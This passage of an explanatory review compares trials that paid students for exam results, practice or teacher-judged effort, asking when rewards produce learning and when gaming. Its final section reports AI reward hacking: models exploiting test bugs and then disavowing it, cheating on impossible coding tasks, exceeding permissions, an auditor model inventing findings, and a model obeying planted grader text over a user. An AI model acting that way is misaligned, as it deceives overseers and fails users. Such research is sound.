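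Parents and teachers may have mattered more. Seventy percent of the girls said their parents had talked to them about the program. One Busia teacher recalled parents asking teachers to "work hard so that [their daughters] can win more scholarships." About 90 percent of the Busia teachers interviewed said parents viewed the program positively, compared with 58 percent in Teso. J-PAL's *Incentives to Learn* concludes that such scholarships work best where parents are involved and hold schools accountable. The results fit that conclusion, but the comparison covers only two districts, and the lightning strike and missing students also set Teso apart.

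The exam may also have helped because it covered what the schools taught, so coming to class and doing the ordinary work was a sensible way to prepare. New York's adaptive tests sometimes went beyond what classes had covered, though its paper tests resembled the state exam.

A trial in Malawi shows that rewarding the top 15 percent can also backfire. Berry, Kim and Son (2021, *When Student Incentives Don't Work*) offered about $10 to fifth to eighth graders who scored in the top 15 percent of their sub-district. Exam scores fell by 0.27σ, and the weakest students lost the most. A second scheme, in which students competed only against others with similar earlier scores, had no significant effect. Berry and colleagues told all students their rank before the competition. They see this as a key difference from Kenya, where weak students might have hoped to win because they didn't know how far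 behind they were. The prize was also much smaller than in Kenya, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of knowing one's rank.

### Israel: cash for a matriculation certificate

In Israel, an exam reward helped girls but not boys. Students there earn the Bagrut, a certificate that most colleges require, by passing national exams in required and elective subjects. *The Effects of High Stakes High School Achievement Awards* (Angrist and Lavy, 2009) describes a trial in 40 schools that education ministry officials selected because few students there earned the certificate. Schools with similar rates were paired, and one school in each pair was randomly chosen to run the program, which offered seniors 6,000 shekels, a little over $1,400, for completing the certificate in 2001. The government had planned to run the program for three years but canceled it after the first year.

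The table shows the difference between the two groups of schools in the share of seniors earning the certificate, in percentage points.

| Seniors | 2000, before the offer | 2001, with the offer | 2002, after the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls | 6.6 (4.6) | 10.5 (4.7) | −1.5 (4.6) |
| Boys | 0.9 (5.0) | −2.2 (4.3) | −2.6 (4.6) |

For both sexes together, the estimated effect in 2001 was a 6.7 percentage point increase in the share of students who earned the certificate. Allan and Fryer's summary appears to list this effect as 0.067σ, although it is not a gain in test scores.

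Girls in the paid schools were already ahead before the offer, so 10.5 points is probably an overestimate of the effect. After adjusting for lasting differences between schools, Angrist and Lavy estimate a gain of about 10 points among girls with above-average earlier results and none among the rest, which would average about 5 points across all girls. The girls who responded were those with a realistic chance of earning the reward, like the students near the threshold in suburban Chicago.

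These girls took only slightly more exams, but more of them met the requirements in mathematics and writing. Among girls in the top quarter, the offer raised attendance at the spring holiday's study sessions by 19 percentage points. It did not change attendance at the winter sessions, which were held before schools heard about the money. So the girls seem to have studied more, and perhaps chosen their exams more carefully. Boys and girls were about equally likely to be close to a certificate, so a difference in closeness does not explain why boys did not respond to the offer.

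The trial had no unrewarded test of what students had learned. Five years later, girls whose earlier results were above average were 8 percentage points more likely to have enrolled in some form of higher education. This is a real benefit, but it is weaker evidence of learning than the Kenyan follow-up tests, because a girl who earned the certificate by choosing her exams more carefully would also have qualified for college.

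## India: paying for practice against paying for the test

The Kenyan and Israeli programs paid for exam results, while Dallas and Houston paid for practice, but those trials differed in too many other ways to show which works better. Hirshleifer (2021), in *Incentives for Effort or Outputs?*, compared the two within a single mathematics program. The 2014–15 trial covered 45 classrooms of fourth to sixth graders in Mumbai and Pune, at schools that mostly served poor families.

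All the classrooms used KA Lite, a free version of the Khan Academy lessons that runs on tablets without a good internet connection. Each unit lasted about six weeks and had seven or eight practice modules, each on one topic, such as multiplying two-digit numbers. Two tests followed. Every student had the same modules and tests, and the groups differed only in what earned points:

- Practice pay: 20 points for each correct practice answer that counted, up to about 2,000 points a unit.
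- Test pay: 125 points for each correct answer on the first test, which had 16 questions, so again up to about 2,000 points.
- No pay.

Students spent their points in an online store that sold items from erasers to chess sets. Two thousand points bought goods worth 200 rupees, a little over $3. Seventeen classrooms had no pay in either unit. The other 28 started with practice pay or test pay, and half of them switched for the second unit.

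### Why there were two tests

Nobody earned points on the second test, which usually came two or three days after the first. It counted as the ordinary unit test for everyone, so all three groups had the same reason to try, which was not true of the first test. The table gives effects relative to no pay, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Measure | Practice pay | Test pay |
|---|---|---|
| Practice mastered | 0.518σ (0.167) | 0.005σ (0.208) |
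| First test | 0.515σ (0.174) | 0.369σ (0.169) |
| Second test, unpaid | 0.577σ (0.172) | 0.242σ (0.170) |

Hirshleifer found no statistically significant gap between the two kinds of pay on the first test, but a significant gap of 0.34σ on the second. The gain from test pay was a third smaller after the payments ended. We would expect this if some of the original gain came from effort on test day, but the drop could also be due to chance.

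The 95 percent interval for practice pay runs from 0.24σ to 0.91σ, so even its lower end is large by Kraft's standards. The interval for test pay runs from −0.09σ to 0.58σ. A second analysis, which tracks changes in each student's scores, gives larger estimates of 0.66σ for practice pay and 0.35σ for test pay. In that analysis, the test-pay estimate is statistically significant by the usual calculation but narrowly misses significance under a method better suited to a small number of classrooms.

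Students earned an average of 1,079 points per unit when paid for practice and 864 when paid for the test. A gain of 0.1σ cost about $0.32 per student with practice pay and $0.60 with test pay. These figures cover only the rewards, not the tablets or the delivery of packages to schools. The $0.60 figure is very uncertain because the true gain from test pay could be close to zero.

The second test drew its questions from the same pools as the practice modules, so the gains would probably be smaller on a broader test. By Kraft's ratios, the 0.58σ gain would shrink to between 0.14σ and 0.29σ, which is still more than a typical education program achieves.

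About a quarter of the students never took the second test, mainly because teachers often didn't give grade-level work to students who were behind. The share was similar in all three groups, so the missing scores probably don't bias the comparison. But without them we can't tell how the weakest students would respond, and in Houston the weakest students lost ground.

### More attention in about the same time

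Unpaid students completed 3.3 modules per unit. Practice pay added 1.1 modules, and test pay added almost none. To master a module, a student had to answer eight of the last ten questions correctly on the first try. Students with practice pay needed 0.39σ fewer questions per module, so they were answering more of them correctly. They also spent about 10 minutes longer on the modules, up from 54 minutes, but that increase is not statistically significant. Among the third of students who practiced longest, those with practice pay also mastered more per minute. Hirshleifer concludes that students with practice pay mainly concentrated harder.

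Paying for time logged in would have been simpler, but Hirshleifer ruled it out because students could log in and then do something else. Classroom visitors often saw students playing games or using the tablet's camera when they were supposed to be practicing. Paying for time would also have given students no reason to concentrate, and most of the improvement seems to have come from concentration. Hirshleifer also decided against paying for each question attempted, because students could have typed random answers.

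Students paid for their test scores practiced no more than unpaid students, even though they had the same modules and the test covered exactly that material. Two of Fryer's four explanations for New York could apply here. The students may have lacked self-control, or they may not have known that practice would raise their scores.

To measure self-control, Hirshleifer's team had the children choose between a small reward that day and a larger one a week later, and then between rewards one and two weeks away. Children counted as present-biased if they demanded more for waiting when the earlier reward came that day. About 16 percent of the children who answered consistently were present-biased. Practice pay raised the scores of present-biased children by about 0.82σ, compared with 0.55σ for other students, while test pay worked about equally well for both groups.

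This supports the idea that quick rewards help impatient students, but Hirshleifer describes the analysis as exploratory. The evidence that present bias mattered more under practice pay than under test pay is only marginally significant. The rewards were also only partly immediate, since students with practice pay saw their points rise as they worked and could shop during the unit, but everyone waited two to three weeks for delivery. Present bias can't explain most of the advantage of practice pay, because students who showed no present bias still gained much more from practice pay than from test pay.

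The classrooms that switched offer a test of the other explanation. If practice pay had taught students that practice raises scores, those who switched from practice pay to test pay should have done better in the second unit than those who had test pay throughout. The estimated carry-over was 0.35σ from practice pay and 0.29σ from test pay, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Students either didn't learn this or didn't act on it, though with seven classrooms in each sequence, the trial could have missed a moderate effect.

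### When practice pay produces more effort

Hirshleifer's model describes a student who chooses how much effort, *e*, to put into the modules. Effort produces mastery, *h*(*e*), and mastery produces a test score, *f*(*h*). The student earns *p*ₘ per unit of mastery and *p*ᵧ per unit of test score, and effort costs *c*(*e*). The student therefore wants the largest possible value of

*p*ₘ*h*(*e*) + *p*ᵧ*f*(*h*(*e*)) − *c*(*e*)

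At the best choice, one more unit of effort earns exactly what it costs:

*h*′(*e*) × (*p*ₘ + *p*ᵧ*f*′(*h*)) = *c*′(*e*)

Here *h*′(*e*) is the mastery gained from one more unit of effort, *c*′(*e*) is the cost of that unit, and *f*′(*h*) is the slope of the test score in mastery, meaning how much the score rises when mastery rises by one unit. With practice pay *p*ᵧ is zero, and with test pay *p*ₘ is zero. Practice pay therefore produces more effort if

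*p*ₘ > *p*ᵧ*f*′(*h*)

In the trial the two prices were about equal, since full marks earned about 2,000 points either way. If the slope is 0.5 and a student raises mastery by 10 percentage points, practice pay gives the student 200 points. Test pay gives 100, because the test score rises by only 5 percentage points. If the student values a reward at the end of the unit at 0.7 of an immediate one, those 100 points are worth 70 now. Test pay would then need a price almost three times as high to produce the same effort.

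The result depends on the slope, as the table shows for the same 10-point rise in mastery:

| Slope | Practice pay | Test pay | Test pay, weighted at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 100 | 70 |
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 140 |
| 2 | 200 | 400 | 280 |

When the slope is 1, paying for practice works better only because the reward comes sooner. Paying for the test works better once the slope exceeds 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

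The two advantages of practice pay in the first row, the low slope and the earlier reward, affect a school differently. Because of the low slope, the school pays 200 points for an improvement that would cost it 100 under test pay, so it gets more effort partly by spending more. The delay under test pay is wasteful because the school pays the full 100 points for a reward that the student values at 70. Hirshleifer could not measure the slope, so the trial doesn't show how much each advantage contributed. The model also omits other ways to learn, such as listening to the teacher, and practice pay would look worse if it drew students away from those.

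### What an eager gamer could have done

Practice was a good proxy for learning in this program because students learned the material by practicing. Each question had a link to a teaching video, and a student who made a mistake saw a worked solution before the next question. Software marked every answer, so payments didn't depend on anyone's opinion of how hard a student had tried.

The rules also prevented the most obvious ways of gaming the rewards. Students typed their answers, so guessing rarely worked. The software drew questions at random from large pools, so neighbors seldom had the same one. Entering the answer from a worked solution earned nothing, because only first attempts counted. Each module paid for at most 13 answers, so students could not keep repeating an easy one for more points. In Houston, by contrast, fifth graders could at first earn money on second-grade exercises.

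Students could still have cheated by having a stronger classmate answer on their tablet or by using a calculator. Either would have raised mastery and reduced the number of questions needed, just as concentration would. But neither would have helped on the second test, where students paid for practice gained about as much as they did in practice, so cheating can't have been their main response.

A student could also master a module, collect the points and forget the material. In the unpaid classrooms, the second test came about 19 days after a student's median module. If the timing was similar elsewhere, much of the learning lasted at least a few weeks.

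Effort diversion is harder to rule out. Students paid for practice may have listened less to the teacher or neglected other subjects, as in Houston, but Hirshleifer had data only from the tablets.

### England: paying for effort that teachers judged

In England, a much larger trial paid students for effort and found little effect on their exam results. Burgess, Metcalfe and Sadoff (2021), in *Understanding the response to financial and non-financial incentives in education*, studied 10,649 students in 63 schools in very poor neighborhoods. The students were in the final year before their GCSEs, the national exams that English students take at 16. Kevan Collins, of the charity that funded the trial, explains in *Cash for grades?* that the charity chose to reward effort because immediate rewards tend to motivate people more than distant ones.

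In 15 schools, students could earn up to £80 in each of four five-week periods: £30 for classwork, £30 for homework, £10 for attendance and £10 for good conduct. To earn the classwork and homework money, students had to finish the work on time and at the level of the target grade their teachers had set. Another 15 schools offered trips, such as a day at an amusement park, for meeting the same standards. The remaining 33 schools were controls.

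The program paid nothing for GCSE results, and examiners outside the schools marked the papers. Colleges and employers use the grades, so students in every group had good reason to try. The effects, with standard errors in parentheses, were:

| Exam | Cash | Trips |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.053σ (0.047) | 0.014σ (0.034) |
| English | −0.001σ (0.052) | 0.029σ (0.060) |
| Science | 0.082σ (0.067) | 0.054σ (0.053) |

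None of the effects is statistically significant, but the interval for cash in mathematics runs from −0.04σ to 0.15σ, which includes the gain from a typical education program. A separate evaluation by the Institute for Fiscal Studies, summarized in the Education Endowment Foundation's *Increasing Pupil Motivation*, gives effect sizes of 0.04 in mathematics and 0.02 in English.

The program may have changed effort very little. Students in the cash schools earned £211 on average. Control students would have earned about the same under the same rules, based on how often they met each standard. The comparison is rough because only 18 control schools kept full records and it ignores other differences between the schools. But it suggests that most of the money paid for things students would have done anyway, as in New York.

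After adjusting for differences between students and schools, Burgess and colleagues find some improvement in classwork, at least among the students they expected to respond most. Even that is uncertain, because the teachers who judged the work knew that money depended on it. Burgess and colleagues acknowledge that teachers could have graded their favorite students generously or set fewer assignments. The software used in India prevented this.

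The average may hide a real response among some students. Burgess and colleagues used characteristics such as sex, ethnicity and home language to predict how much each student would benefit, leaving out that student's own results. They report gains of 0.1σ to 0.2σ for the more responsive half. The 0.2σ figure looks too high, because it seems to include the amount by which these students would have trailed the others without any program. For mathematics, their regression gives effects of 0.135σ for cash and 0.121σ for trips, and only the cash effect is clearly significant. The predictions also drew on the results of each student's schoolmates, so an unusually good year at one school could have made its students look responsive.

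Language explains much of the difference in how students responded to cash. Of the more responsive half, 16 percent spoke English as an additional language, compared with 84 percent of the other half. Cash raised mathematics scores by 0.136 standard deviations among native English speakers and had no visible effect on the rest. Burgess and colleagues suggest that the children of immigrants were already working hard. Some of their parents may also not have understood the letters about the program.

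In England, the payments did not seem to divert effort from subjects that earned no money, such as French and history, where grades neither rose nor fell. This is limited reassurance, because students hardly changed their effort and so had little to divert.

### Setting goals without money

Two experiments with American college students also compared tasks with results, but the students set goals instead of being paid. *Using Goals to Motivate College Students* (Clark, Gill and colleagues, 2018) covers nearly 4,000 students in an introductory economics course. In the first year, a randomly chosen half set goals for their course grade or exam scores. In the second year, half of a new group set goals for how many online practice exams they would complete, up to five before each of three exams. The goals were private, and students received reminders of them.

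| Outcome | Effect of setting goals | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Practice exams completed, task goals | 0.102σ | 0.017 |
| Course points, task goals | 0.068σ | 0.086 |
| Course points, grade goals | 0.028σ | 0.452 |

Task goals led students to complete about half a practice exam more than the average of 8.6 without goals. Almost all of the response came from men, whose course points rose by 0.159 standard deviations, while women's did not change. In the published version, Clark, Gill and colleagues (2020) call the overall effect on course performance "marginally significant".

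The researchers explain the results partly by present bias. A student can take a practice exam this week, while a grade comes later and depends partly on luck. Students may also be wrong about which kinds of study would raise their grade, and a task goal can point them to one their teacher knows is useful. Since no money depended on the goals, students gained nothing by clicking through a practice exam without thinking.

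These experiments are only weak evidence that tasks make better goals than grades. Clark and colleagues warn against comparing the experiments directly, because they took place in different years and students in the first had to download their practice exams. Task goals added 0.74 points out of 100 to the course total and grade goals added 0.30. The difference of 0.44 points is smaller than its standard error of about 0.59.

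## Comparing the trials: what separates learning from gaming

In India, students learned more when they were rewarded for practice than when they were rewarded for a test, but the programs as a whole do not follow such a simple pattern. The table compares the main cases, and its last column gives the response that best fits each. Researchers randomized the offer in every program except Georgia's.

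| Program | Paid for | Check | Paid measure | Unrewarded test | Search for gaming | Best-fitting response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Books read | Library quiz | 12 books each, no control count | Up in English, perhaps down in Spanish | None reported | Learning in English, perhaps effort diversion in Spanish |
| New York | Test scores | Standardized tests | Flat or down | Flat | None reported | No response |
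| Chicago | Course grades | Teachers' grading | Slightly up | Flat | Unpaid courses only | Unclear |
| Houston | Mathematics exercises | Short test at school | More than doubled | Mathematics slightly up, reading down | Other subjects only | Learning by strong students, effort diversion by weak ones |
| Mexico, student pay | Exam scores | Outside monitors | Up | Flat or down | Compared answers | Copying, some learning |
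| Mexico, combined pay | Exam scores | Outside monitors | Up a lot | Up, but imprecise | Compared answers | Learning and copying |
| Georgia | B average | Professors' grading | Up | None | Course loads | Picking easier work |
| Canada, money and help | Grade average | Professors' grading | Up for women | Later grades up for women | Course choices | Probably learning by women, no response by men |
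| Surprise offers, US | One test score | The test itself | Usually up | No consistent change | Students had no time to study | Higher test-day effort |
| Kenya, Busia | Top exam scores | Outside monitors | Up | Up years later | Surveys and score patterns | Learning |
| India, practice pay | Correct practice answers | Software | Up | Up | No direct search | Learning |
| India, test pay | Test score | Software | Up | Up, but not significantly | No direct search | Unclear |
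| England | Effort and attendance | Teachers' judgment | Little change | No significant change | None reported | Mostly no response |

### Where "pay for inputs, not outputs" holds

Fryer's explanation, the best known, is that paying for inputs works and paying for outputs does not. In slides from April 2010, Fryer estimated that well-designed incentives gained students 2.2 to 3.1 months of schooling, at a cost of $14 per student in Dallas and $533 in Washington. Cutting classes from 22 pupils to 15 gained 2.8 months for $4,660. In a later presentation, published by The Hamilton Project (2022), an economic policy group, Fryer advised, "Do provide incentives for inputs, not outputs."

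The trial in India is the best evidence for the rule because it compared paying for inputs with paying for outputs within one program. Hirshleifer cites one similar comparison from outside schools, in which Mohanan and colleagues (2021) paid health workers for either inputs or outputs. They found the two equally effective, but paying for inputs was much more cost-effective.

The Kenyan scholarship is the clearest evidence that paying for exam results can produce learning. It rewarded only those results, yet the Busia girls still scored higher on different tests four to five years later. Mexico's combined payments also rewarded exam results and probably produced a good deal of learning. Paying for inputs changed little in England, and in Houston it left the weakest students no better at mathematics and worse at reading.

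Inputs and outputs are also harder to separate than the rule implies. Hirshleifer concedes that mastering a practice module could count as "an intermediate output", since students earned points only for correct answers. Children in Dallas and Houston also had to pass a short test before they were paid. In India, students earned points while they worked, and the work itself taught them the material. The rule probably holds when a school can identify an activity that teaches and that students would otherwise do too little of or do carelessly.

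### Closeness to learning and the quality of the check

Gaming should be rare when students can hardly earn the reward without learning. The results of paying students to practice in India fit this explanation, as do those of paying for books in Dallas, at least for children tested in English. But New York's paper tests closely resembled the state exam, and students improved on neither. The weakest students in Houston did the paid exercises without getting better at mathematics. Paying for work that is closely linked to learning makes gaming harder, but it doesn't ensure that students respond to the reward or that the work suits them.

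A better check also prevents only some kinds of gaming. Students in Mexico could copy from a neighbor, while the software in India usually gave neighbors different questions. But Mexico's control schools had the same monitors as the paid schools and much less copying, so the weak check led to copying mostly where students had money to gain.

Even a perfectly accurate check misses what it doesn't measure. If Georgia's professors had graded every course fairly, students would still have protected their averages by withdrawing from hard ones. Kremer and colleagues cite a similar result from New Mexico, where scholarship eligibility raised students' grades while they completed fewer credit hours. In Houston, the test after each exercise was reasonable evidence of a mathematics skill but could not show that a child was reading less.

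### Knowing how to improve

Fryer reports that when schools in New York quizzed students on the payment program, 90 percent understood its basic structure. But the interviews suggest that students didn't know how to raise their scores. The responses in Houston and among women in Canada also suggest that knowing how to improve matters.

The results from India fit this explanation less well. Staff told every class how the practice modules worked and why the worked examples were useful, and the test covered exactly that material. Students paid for test scores still did no extra practice. Telling students how to improve may not be enough, since Hirshleifer cites research in which even college students who tried a more effective way of studying did not recognize that it was better.

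Knowing how to earn a reward can also lead students to game it. The Mexican students who copied knew that copying could raise their scores, and Georgia's freshmen evidently understood the withdrawal rules.

### Breadth, stakes and repetition

Paying for a single subject can pull effort away from the others. In Houston, paying for mathematics shifted parents' attention as well as children's effort. Fryer and Holden found that parents in the paid schools were 12 percentage points more likely to ask their children more about mathematics than about reading. Washington paid for behaviors that could help in any subject, and scores probably rose in both mathematics and reading. Kenya based its rewards on an exam that covered five subjects.

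But rewarding a broad range of work is neither necessary nor sufficient for producing learning without gaming. Mexico's program paid only for mathematics, and students reported spending no less time on other subjects. Chicago's program paid for grades in five courses without any visible gain on the later test, and Ohio's paid for scores in five subjects but raised them in only one. Georgia's scholarship depended on grades in nearly every course a student finished, which gave students a reason to withdraw from some.

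The size of the payment doesn't separate learning from gaming either. Mexico's large payments increased copying, while small prizes in China did not. But Kenya's scholarship was also large for the families involved, and the girls learned. Chicago's program paid far more per child than Dallas's but showed little sign of producing learning, while Dallas children tested in English gained. More money gives students a stronger reason to respond, but they may respond by studying, by copying or, as in Mexico, by doing both.

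Repeating a program can also increase both learning and gaming. In Mexico's student-pay schools, cheating and the estimated learning gains grew together over three years. Most of the other programs ended within a year, and each group of Kenyan girls competed only once. Those trials could easily have missed gaming that students learn from experience.

### The cheapest way to earn the reward

Students seem to choose the easiest way to earn the reward among those they know about and can manage, which would explain most of the results in the table. In India, students concentrated on the practice questions. Many students in Mexico copied, and some in Georgia took fewer courses. Students in New York knew of no easy way to improve and stood to gain little by finding one, so they carried on as before.

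This would explain why a larger payment can produce more learning in one school and more cheating in another. It also suggests that making gaming harder will help only if students have a manageable way to earn the reward honestly, since otherwise they may stop trying.

However, the explanation is too flexible to count as well tested. Nobody measured how hard each option was for students, so it is easy to decide afterward that whatever they did must have been the easiest. It also doesn't explain why Kenyan girls with almost no chance of winning improved, unless their teachers or classmates caused the improvement. A direct test would randomly assign strict monitors to half the schools in a program that pays for exam scores, which none of the trials in the table did.

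### Limits of the comparison

Few researchers looked for cheating, so the lack of reported cheating is weak evidence that students were honest. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organization, cites monitors' records in describing the Kenyan scores as "not significantly affected by cheating", but Mexico had outside monitors too. The later tests in Kenya are much better evidence.

Many of the trials were also too small to detect effects that would have justified their cost. Fryer calculates that an effect of 0.016σ would have given Chicago's program a 5 percent return. Detecting an effect that small with 80 percent power requires a standard error of about 0.006σ (0.016/2.8). The standard error for reading in Chicago was 0.028σ, nearly five times as large. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of schools, the trial would have needed about 24 times as many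 schools, or 960 instead of 40.

Pooling the results from Dallas, New York and Chicago gives a more precise estimate of the effect on reading, −0.008σ, with an interval from −0.04σ to 0.03σ. A substantial average gain is therefore unlikely, but the estimate combines three different programs and could hide a success in one of them.

Each trial assigned schools or students to groups at random, but the choice of which program ran in which country was not random. Dallas paid seven- and eight-year-olds for books, while Georgia gave scholarships to college freshmen. The programs also differed in teachers, tests, family income and how long students waited for payment. With so many differences and only 13 rows, some explanations will fit by chance. Fryer urges readers to treat the results from the three American cities as specific to the payments tested there.

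### Does payment destroy intrinsic motivation?

Some psychologists object to paying students even when it raises scores. In a 1971 experiment, Edward Deci paid college students to solve puzzles and then stopped paying them. Afterward, they spent less of their free time on the puzzles than they had before being paid. Deci's theory is that rewards can reduce people's interest in a task by making them feel controlled, but can increase it by showing them they are doing well. In *Punished by Rewards* (1993), the writer Alfie Kohn went further and argued that rewards control people much as punishments do.

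Psychologists disagree about how widely rewards harm motivation. Kremer and colleagues cite two reviews of laboratory experiments. Deci, Koestner and Ryan concluded in 1999 that rewards often reduce interest and satisfaction, but Cameron, Banko and Pierce reviewed more than 100 experiments in 2001 and concluded that the harm was limited.

Fryer measured intrinsic motivation by asking students to rate seven statements, such as "I thought this was a boring activity," from "not at all true" to "very true".

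| City | Effect on motivation | Standard error | Surveys returned, paid schools | Surveys returned, control schools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | −0.020σ | 0.068 | 80% | 89% |
| New York, seventh grade | −0.048σ | 0.049 | 58% | 27% |
| Chicago | 0.017σ | 0.065 | 35% | 39% |

None of these effects is statistically significant, but every confidence interval includes a loss of 0.1σ. In New York, the gap in return rates is large enough to bias the comparison, because the students who answered in one group of schools may have been quite different from those who answered in the other. Fryer adds that the payments may have been a weak test of the theory, since they barely changed what students did.

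The Houston trial avoids that last problem. The payments there clearly changed what students did, but intrinsic motivation did not change significantly. More than 80 percent of each group returned the survey. Surveys in Kenya found no worsening of students' attitudes toward school. These results make severe and widespread damage to motivation unlikely.

Still, a questionnaire about enjoyment differs from Deci's measure, which was what people chose to do once nobody was paying them. Lasting gains in test scores don't show that students stayed interested, because they can keep a skill after losing interest in it. Some groups also showed signs of harm. Weaker students in Amsterdam did worse when offered a reward, and tutored children near Chicago may have tried less on an unpaid test soon after a paid one. *Unintended Consequences of Rewards for Student Attendance* (Visaria, Dehejia and colleagues,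 2016) found that after a program in India stopped rewarding attendance, students who had attended poorly at the start came to class less often than they would have without the program, and their test scores fell.

Fryer's presentation advises schools not to "believe incentives destroy intrinsic motivation". That is reasonable for the average student, but too confident for students who are already struggling. Many children have little interest in schoolwork to begin with, which may be why the damage seen in experiments with enjoyable puzzles is hard to find in classrooms.

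### Meta-analyses and recent trials

A meta-analysis helps with the problem of small trials by combining the results of many studies. *Effects of performance-based financial incentives on higher education students* (Lintner, 2024) combined 18 randomized trials with 20,286 students and found that payments increased the number of credits students earned. Georgia's lighter course loads are therefore not the usual result of paying college students. But credits measure courses passed, not how much students learned or how hard the courses were. A meta-analysis also can't detect gaming that the original trials didn't measure.

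Recent trials of learning software suggest that schools can get students to practice without paying them. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026) studied Khan Academy's mathematics software in India. When schools set aside weekly practice time and supervised it, average use rose from 7.2 to 47.4 minutes a week, and mathematics scores rose by almost 0.5σ over 31 weeks. Hirshleifer found a similar gain, 0.58σ, from rewarding practice, though the trials used different tests and students. Hirshleifer's students already had class time for the software, and the rewards mainly made them concentrate harder. Supervision and rewards may therefore solve different problems, and a school could use both.

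The gains from such software are not always so large. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, highlights a gain of 0.14σ among below-grade-level students in an independent trial of Khanmigo, the organization's AI tutor. That figure is adjusted for a full year of active participation, so it isn't comparable to the payment trials' intent-to-treat effects.

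Other recent trials have combined AI tools with rewards, but they offered the same rewards to every group and so cannot show what the rewards did:

- *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a programming course for high school students in Taipei, who could earn a certificate to use in college applications. All of them had an AI tutor, and the trial compared two ways of choosing practice problems. The analysis leaves out students flagged for cheating, which is sensible for comparing the two methods but hides one possible response to the certificate.
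- *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) reports a study in which participants taught themselves about large language models. The top 10 percent on the final exam received $150 on top of a $50 base payment.
- *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) covers university students learning Python or game theory. Their pay depended on assignment scores, exam scores and speed. One group could use GPT during lessons and assignments, but the final exam restricted its use.

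The last of these designs comes closest to a test of gaming with AI tools. Students with GPT could raise their assignment scores and finish sooner by letting it do the work, and the exam would measure what they had learned. To find out whether payment led more students to let GPT do the work, researchers would only need to pay a randomly chosen half of them for their assignments.

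## Reward gaming in AI training, set beside the school trials

In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually another program, scores the AI system's work. Like the students in Mexico who were paid for exam scores and found ways to raise them without learning mathematics, AI systems have found ways to score well without doing the intended task. AI researchers can study this behavior more closely than economists can study students, because they can train two copies of the same system differently and compare them.

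Researchers were worried about reward hacking before most of the evidence for it existed. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues listed it among the practical problems of AI safety. In 2022, Leo Gao and colleagues optimized language models to score well on a proxy for human judgment, then checked the results with a second scoring model that stood in for the true goal. The second score rose at first, then fell as they pushed the proxy score higher.

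### Passing the tests without doing the task

A coding model usually earns its reward when its program passes a set of automatic tests. It can write a correct program or find another way to make the tests pass, much as a student can get an answer right by solving the problem or by copying from a neighbor.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this behavior in models from several developers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had noticed impossibly high scores on its own tasks. The models had exploited bugs in the scoring code or interfered with the task setup. When METR asked about such strategies, the models disavowed them, and their answers showed that they understood what the user wanted. Presumably the Mexican students who copied also knew that the exam was supposed to test their own work.

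In Mexico, researchers had to infer copying from suspicious matches between answers, so they probably missed students who copied only a little. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) avoids this problem by changing coding tasks so that a program can pass the tests only by violating the instructions. For example, the instructions might call for a function that adds two numbers, while the test requires it to return 5 for 2 + 2. Frontier models frequently cheated on such tasks, and stronger models generally cheated more.

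Impossible tasks measure gaming when the temptation is greatest, because honest work scores zero. These results therefore don't show how often models cheat on ordinary tasks. In the earlier example of copying in Mexico, a student who would score 50 alone copied from a neighbor who would score 60, at a cost of 20, only once a point was worth 2. If the same student would score zero alone, copying would be worthwhile once a point was worth 20/60, or about 0.33, a sixth as much.

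The higher rates among stronger models have at least two possible explanations. Stronger models may be better at finding loopholes, or their training may have made them more inclined to use the loopholes they find. A test that counts only successful cheating can't easily separate these explanations.

Newer models don't all game more than older ones. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested in one of its standard setups. OpenAI later built a test of whether models exceed their permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards used in the released product, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time, while the later GPT-6 Astra never did. This suggests that developers can sharply reduce at least one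 kind of misconduct related to gaming, although exceeding permissions is not quite the same as gaming a score, and a developer's own test is weaker evidence than an outside one.

### Rewards that depend on a judge

When no automatic test exists, developers often use another model to score the work. Similarly, in England's payment trial, teachers decided whether students' effort had earned the money.

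Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to act as an auditor, which questions another model to find out whether it behaves badly. They tried two rewards that scored each investigation separately:

- A score for how concerning the auditor's findings were. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings.
- A yes-or-no reward for investigating models in which the researchers had planted a hidden bad behavior. The auditor learned to state conclusions that it had not established.

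A school that paid pupils for each mistake they found in a textbook would have the first problem if it also paid for mistakes they made up.

Rosu and Wang then had the judge compare two investigations of the same model in the same scenario. This reward was harder to game. They also had to include models with nothing to find, because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms. In the best version, half of the training used such models.

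| Measure | Trained auditor | Larger model, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Audit quality | 72.7 | 68.0 |
| Realism of the investigation | 14.0, up from 4.6 | 13.1 |

The auditor started as Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and its score for avoiding false alarms stayed at 99.6. It seems to have become a better auditor, because it did well on held-out evaluations, which are comparable to an unrewarded test, and on harder targets in a different software setup. Realism improved even though the researchers did not reward it separately, whereas in Houston students did worse in the unrewarded subjects.

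The experiment changed the reward and kept the general task the same, so it is closer to a direct comparison of reward rules than most of the school evidence. But it doesn't show that comparing pairs always works. For example, a judge that rates confident reports higher could still choose the more confident of two unfounded ones.

### Following the grader more as training continues

Copying nearly tripled over three years in the Mexican schools that paid students. Højmark and colleagues, of OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, looked for a related trend during one model's training.

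They measured reward-seeking, in which a model's behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The same team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), explains that reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. A model that has learned to skip difficult tests may be repeating a narrow habit without reasoning about rewards, while a reward-seeking model may behave well as long as the grader rewards good behavior. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray text in the request described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

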